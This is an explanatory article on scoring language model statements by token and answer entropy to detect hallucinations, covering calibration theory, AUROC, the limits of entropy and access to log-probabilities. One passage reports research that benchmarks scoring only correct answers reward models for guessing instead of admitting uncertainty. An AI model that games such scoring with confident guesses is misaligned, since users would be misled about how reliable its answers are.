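# Using the entropy of a language model's outputs to prefer factual statements

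## What does it mean to prefer low-entropy statements?

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time. Before each piece, it computes a probability for every piece that could come next. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is close to zero when nearly all the probability is on one option, and large when many options are about equally likely. One proposal for making language models more truthful is to score a model's statements by the entropy of these probabilities and prefer the statements with low scores. A system could apply this preference while answering, by withholding or replacing high-entropy statements. Developers could also train the model to produce low-entropy text more often.

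The proposal rests on a hypothesis, stated by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, that a model asked the same question many times should give much the same answer if it knows the answer and varied answers if it doesn't. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of varied answers in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. If a model had no information about a birthday and spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, its answers would have an entropy of ln 365, or about 5.9 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). For Einstein's birthday, which training text repeats many times, the entropy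 should be near zero.

Most of the evidence on this guess comes from short-answer questions and from small and mid-sized models, with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters, so it applies less directly to long documents and the largest models.

### How a model writes

Models read and write in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, then

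$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It goes on until it draws an end marker or hits a length limit.

Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the front-runners. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with logits 2, 1 and 0:

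| Temperature | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 1.02 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the program always takes the top token. At temperature 1, dividing by $T$ changes nothing, which is why *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) treats that setting as the model's intrinsic distribution. The logits and the ranking of the tokens are the same in all three rows. Lowering the temperature halves the entropy here but adds no facts to the model, so low entropy can't be valuable in itself. If it is useful, that is because of what it reveals about the distribution the model started with, and anyone comparing entropies has to hold the temperature fixed.

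### Entropy, surprisal and perplexity

Shannon entropy is a sum over the options. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, define token entropy, the entropy of the next-token distribution at one position, as

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

with the natural logarithm. It runs from 0, when one token has all the probability, up to $\log d$ for a vocabulary of $d$ tokens, when all of them are equally likely.

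If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 at some position, the entropy terms are about 0.030, 0.078 and 0.046, which add up to 0.15 nats. For four tokens at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the terms are 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230, for a total of 1.28. Four equally likely tokens would give ln 4, or 1.39, so the second distribution is close to uniform.

The surprisal of a token is its negative log-probability. In the first distribution, the most likely token has a surprisal of 0.03, and the token with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. Entropy is the average surprisal of all the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so it describes the distribution before the model samples a token. A low-entropy distribution can therefore still occasionally produce a token with high surprisal.

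In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales (2020) relate entropy to the chance of an error at a given position, and the log-probability of the chosen token to the chance that this token is wrong. In their speech-recognition tests, log-probability was slightly better at finding wrong words.

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal of the tokens in a text. If a model writes three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the surprisals are 0.105, 0.693 and 0.223, the mean is 0.34, and the perplexity is about 1.4. Perplexity can be read as an effective number of options, so a model choosing evenly among four tokens at every step has a perplexity of 4. It is easy to confuse with mean token entropy, which averages entropy instead of surprisal over the positions of an output. Both are standard scores and tend to rise and fall together on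 typical text, but at each step, surprisal depends on which token was sampled and entropy does not.

One can also compute the entropy over whole answers by applying Shannon's formula to the distribution over all the answers the model might give. The probability of each answer is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. There are too many possible answers to list, so researchers estimate the entropy from samples, as Kadavath and colleagues did with 200 answers per question.

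Answer-level entropy is a property of the question, not of any one answer, which the phrase "prefer low-entropy statements" tends to hide. If a model asked for the capital of France would reply "Paris" nine times in ten and "Toulouse" once, the entropy is 0.33 nats whichever reply it gives. A user can compare that entropy with another question's to see which question is safer, but it gives no reason to choose Paris over Toulouse. The surprisals do, because Paris has a surprisal of 0.11 nats and Toulouse 2.30. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) write uncertainty as a function of the question alone and confidence as a function of the question and one particular answer. Plenty of work ignores this distinction. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) objects to this, because it found confidence to be a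 more reliable guide to whether a given response is correct. Mean token entropy is an intermediate case, because two different answers to the same question lead the model through different positions and so can get different scores.

### Confidence, consistency and truth

People read a low score in at least three ways, and only some of them follow from the definition.

Low entropy implies that the model is confident. Entropy is the average surprisal, which can't be lower than the surprisal of the most likely token, so that token's probability must be at least $e^{-H}$. An entropy of 0.15 nats, for example, guarantees a probability of at least 0.86. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can strongly favour one token and still have high entropy. If one token has probability 0.6 and the other 0.4 is spread evenly over a thousand more, the entropy is 3.4 nats.

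Low entropy over whole answers implies consistency, meaning that repeated samples agree, but low mean token entropy does not. Suppose a twenty-token sentence gives someone's date of birth. Nineteen tokens are routine and have an entropy of 0.05 each, while the token that fixes the date has an entropy of 3. The mean is only about 0.2, yet a second sample would probably give a different date. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, build a formal argument on cases of this kind, where a right and a wrong answer differ at one decisive token and are equally predictable after it. Entropy can also be high when the samples agree on the fact. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that a model that splits its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" has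 high entropy over wordings but no uncertainty about the fact. They propose semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before measuring the spread.

A low-entropy statement isn't necessarily true. A model that has learned a common misconception can repeat it every time with a sharply peaked distribution, and Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, say that entropy measures "fail completely" on such errors. Sebastian Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that semantic entropy has the same limitation: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions also says "I don't know" with low entropy, so entropy can't distinguish an honest refusal from a confident correct answer. Any link between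 low entropy and truth has to come from how models learn and what they learn from, so it has to be measured empirically.

### Keeping score

The failure to be measured is usually called hallucination, which here means a plausible but false statement produced by a model, close to the "plausible falsehoods" of Kalai and colleagues. In a blog post accompanying its *Nature* paper on semantic entropy, the Oxford group OATML (2024) complained that the word had come to cover almost every kind of error. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), the paper itself, focuses on a narrower class, confabulations, which are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right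 variant of the KRAS protein and sometimes a wrong one. A misconception that a model repeats every time is a hallucination in Kalai and colleagues' sense but not a confabulation.

Villani and colleagues leave the definition open and let an "oracle", either a human expert or another language model, label each output. That is flexible, but it means that a detection figure is only as meaningful as the labels behind it. The same entropy score can look good or bad depending on whether the labels include the errors it has no hope of catching. (Farquhar and colleagues, to their credit, tested against wrong answers of every kind.)

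Given labels, one can check whether a score is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the answers to which a calibrated language model gives 80% probability should be right. Kalai and colleagues report that base models, which have learned only to predict text, are often well calibrated. Post-training, the later stage that uses instructions, human preferences or reinforcement learning, can make calibration worse. A raw entropy such as 0.15 nats isn't a probability of being right, so it has to be converted into one before its calibration can be checked.

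Raw entropy can rank answers, and the usual measure of ranking is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose a model gives two right answers, with entropies of 0.2 and 0.6, and two wrong ones, with entropies of 0.4 and 1.3. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one makes four pairs. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is three out of four, or 0.75. Plain entropy over wordings had an average AUROC of 0.69 across the 30 combinations of model and task that Farquhar and colleagues tested.

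AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score in the toy example would leave it at 0.75. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns every answer a probability of 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the scores don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A study that reports only one of these measures can miss faults that the other would reveal.

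### Where the idea comes from

Malinin and Gales developed much of the framework in 2020 for machine translation and speech recognition, using groups of separately trained models. They distinguished uncertainty about single tokens from uncertainty about whole sequences, and divided sequence uncertainty by length so that outputs would not seem uncertain just because they were long. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested the scatter hypothesis on models of up to 52 billion parameters. They found that answer entropy had some predictive power but was not a robust measure of a model's knowledge, partly because larger models could write many different correct solutions to the same programming problem. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues published a developed version in *Nature* in 2024.

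## Why might low entropy go with truth, and why might it not?

The case for a link between low entropy and truth starts with how developers train base models. They show the model real text and measure its log-loss at each position, which is the surprisal of the token that came next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over an enormous body of text.

Suppose a question turns up many times in that text, followed by answer A 90% of the time and answer B the other 10%. A model that gives the answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33 nats. A model that gives 0.99 and 0.01 does worse, at 0.47, because it pays 4.6 nats every time B turns up. A model that splits its probability evenly pays 0.69. In general, if the text has frequencies $q$ and the model has probabilities $p$, the average loss is

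$$-\sum_v q_v \log p_v = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when $p$ equals $q$ and positive otherwise. So the model gets its lowest loss by copying the frequencies, and its entropy is then the entropy of the text itself.

If many documents state a fact and agree on it, one answer has a frequency close to 1 and the others close to 0, so a well-trained model learns a concentrated distribution. If no document states the fact, the model has only general patterns to use, such as that people are born on every day of the year, and it predicts best by spreading its probability over many answers. If a single document states it, the distribution falls somewhere in between, depending on how much the model retains. Low entropy should therefore go with truth if what many documents agree on is mostly true.

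### From matching frequencies to calibration

Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that log-loss training also produces calibration. They consider all responses to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, and define $\delta$ as the difference between the total probability of those responses under the model and their total probability in real text. If the model's probabilities for those responses are multiplied by a factor $s$, and all probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one, the slope of the loss at $s = 1$ has magnitude $\delta$. So if $\delta$ isn't zero, a small adjustment would lower the loss, and training should already have made that adjustment if the model is flexible enough. Having $\delta = 0$ is a weak condition, since a model that gives every string the same probability also meets it.

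That argument concerns strings, but a fact can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend it to meanings. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning but is right only 60% of the time in such cases, it could lower its loss by reducing the probability of every wording of that meaning. To do this while writing one token at a time, it has to be able to predict which meaning it will express. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no such improvement remains. They conjecture that training brings models to this point, and support the conjecture with weaker proofs and experiments.

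They sampled 50 answers per question from models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a billion parameters. Calibration often failed after post-training. It also failed when models reasoned step by step through maths problems, since a model can't predict its answer before doing the working. On grade-school problems, the base models' most common answer after step-by-step reasoning was almost always right, although many of the samples gave other answers.

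So the hypothesis has real support for a calibrated base model. If the model's entropy over meanings is 0.15 nats, its top answer has a probability of at least 0.86, and that answer should be right at least 86% of the time on average.

Researchers have found parts of models that seem to serve this purpose. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several models with up to 7 billion parameters. A neuron here is a single unit whose output the model adds to a running internal vector. The model rescales this vector to a standard size and then converts it into logits. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the vector's 768 directions have almost no effect on the logits, and the entropy neurons' output lies almost entirely in those directions. Their output makes the vector longer, so the rescaling shrinks its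 components in the other directions, which pulls the logits closer together. Like raising the temperature, this increases entropy while hardly changing the ranking of the tokens.

One of these neurons slightly raised the loss where GPT-2 Small was right and prevented large losses where it was confidently wrong. The same neuron was active when a passage repeated itself and the model gave the continuation a very high probability. Limiting the neuron's activation to its earlier average during the repetition cut the entropy by up to 70%. Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that move the output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens, which the model relies on when it is uncertain. Hedging of this kind lowers log-loss, so it fits the calibration argument. Two models that rank answers the same way can therefore have different entropies because one hedges more.

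### Why a calibrated model makes errors

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, show that even perfect training data would not prevent false statements. They imagine a model that writes without a prompt and is trained on documents that contain no errors and at most one fact each. The facts are arbitrary, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, so the model can't work them out from a rule.

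Their result builds on an estimate named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are for people who appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate is that about 20% of further mentions would be for people who haven't appeared at all. A calibrated model makes birthday statements that aren't in its training text at about the same rate, but it has no information about those dates, so about 20% of its birthday statements should be false. The facts that appear once are used to estimate how many facts are missing from the training text, and they needn't be the ones the model gets wrong.

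If $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts that appear exactly once among $n$ documents, then with at least 99% probability

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

provided that all the unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. The third term is tiny when there are vastly more false statements than true ones, and the fourth is 0.007 for a million documents. If half of all posts about lunch appear once, a calibrated model should make up about half of its lunch posts. Titles of articles tend to appear many times, so the theorem gives no reason for models to invent them, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. Nor does it apply to arithmetic, which follows rules.

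Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how hallucination varies with the share of facts seen only once in training. They used n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved hallucination in some cases and made the models less calibrated. Giving up some calibration can therefore reduce errors, but only up to a point. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove under similar assumptions that a model that produces statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate whether or not it is calibrated.

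Kalai and colleagues generalise the theory by comparing writing with judging. They define a task named Is-It-Valid, in which half the statements are valid, half are random errors, and the job is to label each one. Any language model can do it: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. With $|V|$ valid statements, they prove that

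$$\text{error rate in writing} \ge 2 \times \text{error rate in judging} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and can't answer "I don't know". One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. If the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, every date falls below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels them all errors. It is right about all the random errors and wrong about all the valid statements, so its error rate in judging is one half. Here $\delta$ is zero, and the bound is $1 - 1/364$, or about 0.997. The true chance of writing a wrong date is 364/365, which is also about 0.997.

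The birthday case also connects the theory to entropy. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 to a single date for each person whose birthday it doesn't know. Those dates match real text only about once in 365 times, so $\delta$ is close to 1. Log-loss training heavily penalizes this. When a base model has to be wrong about arbitrary facts, its answers should therefore have high entropy, which is the signal a detector needs.

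Other errors can have low entropy. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered either 2 or 3, though the correct answer is 1. They attribute this to a poor model, partly because models read tokens instead of letters. Answers split between two numbers have an entropy of at most 0.69 nats, compared with 5.9 for the unknown birthday.

The calibration argument also covers only training on log-loss. In the *Nature* version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that tests which count only correct answers reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025 gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such scoring, a model also does best by always giving its most likely answer. Suppose its evidence supports three answers with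 probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If it samples answers in those proportions, its expected score is 0.345. If it always gives the first answer, its expected score rises to 0.40 and its entropy falls from 1.08 nats to zero, though it has learned nothing about the question. Reinforcement learning on a score like this would push the model towards low entropy whether or not it knows the fact.

### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about words

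Even a perfectly trained base model has high entropy in places where it is unlikely to make a mistake. Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and can be reduced with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in what is being predicted. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a fair coin, whose next toss no model can predict however much data it has. In ordinary text, most aleatoric uncertainty comes from the writer's freedom in what to say next and how to say it.

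In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) try to separate uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge from uncertainty that comes from having many acceptable ways to continue a text. In a blog post about the work, they compare two sentences. In the first, a model writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland" and gives "Finland" a probability of 5%. The low probability is a good reason to suspect the claim, and the lake is in fact in Sweden. In the second, the model writes "Sweden has beautiful lakes" and gives "lakes" 5%, but the other 95% may be on "landscapes", "cities" and "people", which are all acceptable too. Both tokens have a surprisal of 3.0 nats, so surprisal alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

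Entropy over whole answers can also be high because a question has many correct answers, even after grouping answers by meaning. A model asked to name a French city might choose evenly among twenty real ones. Its entropy is ln 20, or 3.0 nats, and it is never wrong. A model that splits its probability evenly between two dates for a battle has an entropy of 0.69 nats and is wrong at least half the time. A filter that preferred low entropy would keep the date and discard the city.

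To label a small model's uncertainty as epistemic or aleatoric, Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model from the same family as a stand-in for the truth about language. They ran both models over Wikipedia articles too new to be in the training data. Where the small model was uncertain, they counted its uncertainty as epistemic if the large model's entropy was near zero, and as aleatoric if the large model was uncertain too. The biggest gaps between the two models tended to fall on dates, people's names and technical terms.

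They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the small model's internal activations, to predict the label without access to the large model. With LLaMA models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.94, while the best threshold on the small model's own entropy reached 0.54. AUROC here measures how well a score separates tokens on which the large model is confident from tokens on which it isn't, not how well it catches false statements. Without further training, the same probe scored 0.82 on code and 0.88 on Stack Exchange posts.

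The comparison puts entropy at a greater disadvantage than is apparent. The two models' entropies are strongly correlated over ordinary text, so to make the test non-trivial the team compared only tokens within a narrow band of small-model entropy, such as 2 to 3 bits. Within such a band, entropy varies too little to help much in telling tokens apart. The experiment does show that the activations carry information about the kind of uncertainty, which the entropy figure doesn't capture. The team also made the task easier by dropping tokens on which the large model's entropy was intermediate. When they put those back, accuracy for the pairing of the 7 and 65 billion parameter models fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

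A second method uses only the small model. It puts a possible completion into the prompt as if it came from another document, and checks whether the model copies it. A model that is uncertain which country Vänern is in should copy a hint, because there is only one right answer. If the hint says that Sweden has beautiful landscapes, the model should still sometimes write "lakes", because both completions are reasonable. This test reached an AUROC of about 0.7 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, against about 0.55 for entropy, but it did no better than chance on the Pythia models, which tended to repeat hints of any kind.

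Ahdritz and colleagues say that their classifiers still miss too many cases on realistic text to be practical. A better classifier also wouldn't correct the large model's own misconceptions. The method uses that model to stand in for a well-read predictor, so it treats any misconception the model has confidently learned as the knowable answer.

### Errors that agree with each other

The original argument depends on documents agreeing mostly on true things. The theory behind it doesn't test that condition because, as Das and Srivastava point out, it has no separate notion of truth. For a model trained on text drawn from Wikipedia, whatever Wikipedia contains counts as fact. In the earlier example with answers at 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.33 nats whether the 90% answer is true or false.

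Mistakes often differ from one another, which makes the right answer easier to pick out. Suppose half of the documents give the right answer to a problem and the other half give wrong ones, spread evenly over twelve possibilities. A model that copies these frequencies assigns a probability of 0.5 to the right answer and about 0.04 to each wrong one, so the right answer is by far the most likely. If all the mistaken documents make the same mistake, the right and wrong answers are equally likely. Entropy is 1.94 nats in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so it is lower where the model's top answer is less reliable.

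Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability each model gave to it and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that simply copied the training frequencies would give the correct solution exactly 50%. When the errors were random, the largest model, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59%, and smaller ones showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, and closer to 50% among solutions of equal length.

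So training on log-loss filtered out some random errors and, in the main experiments, none of the systematic ones. The exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem. Training partly filtered it out, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. These are tiny models trained on artificial text, although a related experiment used models with up to 3 billion parameters. In that experiment, the correct share was about 7 points below 50% when the model could predict the form of the false answer from the problem, and about 5 points above 50% when the errors were less predictable.

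### Two propositions on entropy and correctness

Srey and colleagues approach the question from the other end and ask what has to hold for any score, entropy included, to separate right answers from wrong ones. Their first proposition uses mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing the score reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. If $p$ is the share of answers that are right, then

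$$\left|\mathrm{AUC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2p(1-p)}}$$

where AUC is the AUROC. The proof has two steps. The first compares the distribution of scores among right answers with the distribution among wrong ones, and shows that AUROC can't be further from one half than the total variation distance between them, which is the largest gap in the probability they give to any event. The second uses a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, to show that $I$ is at least $2p(1-p)$ times that distance squared.

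With $I = 0.01$ nats and half the answers right, the bound is $\sqrt{0.01/0.5}$, or 0.141, so the AUROC must lie between about 0.36 and 0.64. A score that revealed every answer's correctness would carry ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If 90% of the answers are right, the same 0.01 nats allows anything from 0.26 to 0.74. Once $I$ reaches 0.125 nats, the bound allows every AUROC from 0 to 1, even at $p = 0.5$. A large $I$ also doesn't guarantee that the score ranks answers well. For instance, right answers might have either very low or very high entropy, with wrong ones in the middle.

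The second proposition is that entropy can carry arbitrarily little information about correctness. The proof constructs a model that has one right and one wrong response to each question, each with probability one half. The two responses are identical up to the token where they first differ. At that token the model has two equally likely options, so the entropy is ln 2, and it is zero everywhere else because the next token is certain. For example, a model that writes "Vänern is in Sweden" half the time and "Vänern is in Norway" the other half produces the same sequence of entropies in both cases. No score computed from those entropies can distinguish the right response from the wrong one, so the information is zero and the AUROC is 0.5.

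To include more ordinary models, Srey and colleagues mix this artificial distribution with any other distribution, which is used with probability $\lambda$. The information is then at most $h(\lambda) + \lambda \ln 2$, where $h(\lambda)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability $\lambda$. This bound shrinks to zero as $\lambda$ does, but it is below 0.01 nats only when $\lambda$ is about 0.001 or less, so the ordinary model supplies at most about one response in a thousand.

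This existence proof shows that entropy doesn't separate right from wrong answers for every possible language model, so anyone who wants to rely on entropy has to show that it works for their model and questions. It doesn't show that trained models resemble the construction. The artificial model has the same entropy when asked for the capital of France as when asked for a stranger's birthday, whereas the entropy hypothesis depends on differences between questions. The model is also perfectly calibrated, since it gives each response a probability of 50% and is right half the time, so calibration alone isn't enough for a useful ranking. In real models, entropy does differ between questions, though by widely varying amounts. In tests by Srey and colleagues on models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, the AUROC of entropy ranged from 0.34 to 0.87.

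## How is an entropy score built from logits?

Testing the hypothesis on a real model requires one number per answer, but a model produces a whole vocabulary of logits at every position. Getting from one to the other takes a few lines of code:

```
function entropy_score(model, prompt, answer):
    for each position j in answer:
        z    = logits of model given prompt + answer before j
        p    = softmax(z)              # temperature 1
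        H[j] = -sum(p * log(p))        # token entropy, in nats
    keep = the positions that count
    return mean, maximum or sum of H over keep
```

The loop adds almost no work during generation, because the model computes the logits anyway. The same code can score text from another source, since the model can process the text in one pass and produce a distribution at every position. The entropies then measure that model's uncertainty, not the writer's.

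The softmax uses temperature 1, even if the program sampled the answer at another temperature, to keep scores comparable. Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, point out that common software usually reports log-probabilities from the raw logits, whatever the sampling temperature. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, does so by default but can be set to return the adjusted values, so the setting is worth checking. The sampling temperature still affects which answer the model writes. When Moslonka and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.6 for one 10-billion-parameter model, their detector's AUROC changed by less than 0.01.

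### Working with only the top few log-probabilities

Interfaces to hosted models often return log-probabilities for only the $K$ most likely tokens, with $K$ at most 20. The total probability of all the other tokens, $Q$, is then known, but not how the model divides it among them. The exact entropy splits into a part that the user can compute and a part that the user can't:

$$H = \left(-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k - Q \log Q\right) + Q\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

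The bracketed term is the entropy when all the unseen tokens are treated as a single "other" token. $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy among the unseen tokens once their probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. It lies between 0 and $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of unseen tokens, so the bracketed term is a lower bound on the full entropy, and adding $Q \log M$ to it gives an upper bound.

Another option is to renormalise, which means dividing the top $K$ probabilities by $1 - Q$ so that they sum to one. This moves probability from the least likely tokens to the most likely ones, so it can't overstate the entropy either. But its result can be higher or lower than the lumped figure, and sometimes it is badly wrong. Moslonka and colleagues simply drop the unseen tokens from the sum, which always gives less than lumping. Three distributions show how much the choice can matter (all figures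 are in nats):

| Distribution | Tokens seen | Exact | Dropped | Renormalised | Lumped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 3 | 1.28 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.28 |
| 0.6, and 0.4 spread evenly over 1,000 tokens | 5 | 3.44 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 40 equally likely tokens | 20 | 3.69 | 1.84 | 3.00 | 2.19 |

In the second row, renormalising makes a very uncertain model look almost certain, because it discards the 40% of the probability outside the top five tokens. Renormalising does best in the third row, where the unseen tokens closely resemble the seen ones. Lumping is the safer default, since it keeps $Q$ in the calculation and comes with an upper bound.

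The choice makes little difference at most positions. Moslonka and colleagues examined 180,000 tokens written by Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, and found that $Q$, the probability outside the top ten tokens, had a median below 0.0001. The model's vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, so lumping those outside the top ten together at such a position underestimates the entropy by at most 0.0001 × ln 131,062, or about 0.001 nats. But $Q$ is largest where the model spreads its probability over many options, and those are the positions a detector is meant to find. A truncated entropy will usually still be high there, which may be enough to rank answers, but it shouldn't be reported as the model's actual entropy.

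### Which interfaces still return log-probabilities?

Fewer OpenAI models return log-probabilities than in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't support them. For the rest of the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the log-probability settings unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, so they should still return log-probabilities when they answer without reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't allow it. Support varies among older models. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user got the top 20 log-probabilities from GPT-5.4, but the same kind of request failed with GPT-5.4-mini.

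Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, users could request between 1 and 20 candidates per step. A developer, J_Kvt, later found that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with two newer models (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply on Google's forum was that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities. Anthropic's compatibility layer, which lets software written for OpenAI's interface use Claude models, ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field empty (Anthropic, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*).

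Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no such restriction. vLLM returns at most 20 log-probabilities per token by default, but the operator can raise the limit to the whole vocabulary, according to an answer in the forum thread *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*.

For some of the strongest closed models, only the developers can compute a logit-based score. Having to switch off reasoning also changes what the score measures. If a model reasons first and its working ends in "42", it will write "42" as its answer with near certainty, whether or not the working was sound. With reasoning off, the entropy reflects the model's uncertainty about the question, but only when the model answers without reasoning, which it does less well.

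### Which tokens should count?

The simplest entropy score includes every token. But most tokens in a sentence are predictable, and some of the uncertain ones affect only the wording. Moslonka and colleagues report that uncertainty about style or phrasing can cause false alarms, especially near the start of an answer, where many openings may be acceptable.

Counting only names, dates and numbers avoids much of this dilution, and the results of Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that names and dates are especially informative. But it requires a second program to find these tokens, and it misses errors in ordinary words, such as the "not" in "Vänern is not in Sweden". Names also often span several tokens, with most of the uncertainty at the start. Once a model has written "New", the next token may well be "York", so averaging over all the tokens of a name dilutes the signal. Taking the sum or the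 maximum within each name avoids this.

For short answers, it may be enough to look at a single token. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, have the model write one answer, always taking the most likely token. They skip any spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", and take the distribution at the first token that carries content. They renormalise its top 100 probabilities, compute the entropy $H$, and define first-token confidence as

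$$\varphi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}$$

Confidence is 1 when a single token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 tokens are equally likely. An entropy of 1.28 nats gives a confidence of 0.72.

Gabriel and Wang tested this on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of two trivia sets, PopQA and TriviaQA. A larger model judged whether each answer was correct. They compared first-token confidence with methods that sample ten more answers and measure how many agree with the original in wording or meaning. They also asked the models to state their confidence as a number.

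| Method | Answers generated | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 11 | 0.791 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.700 |

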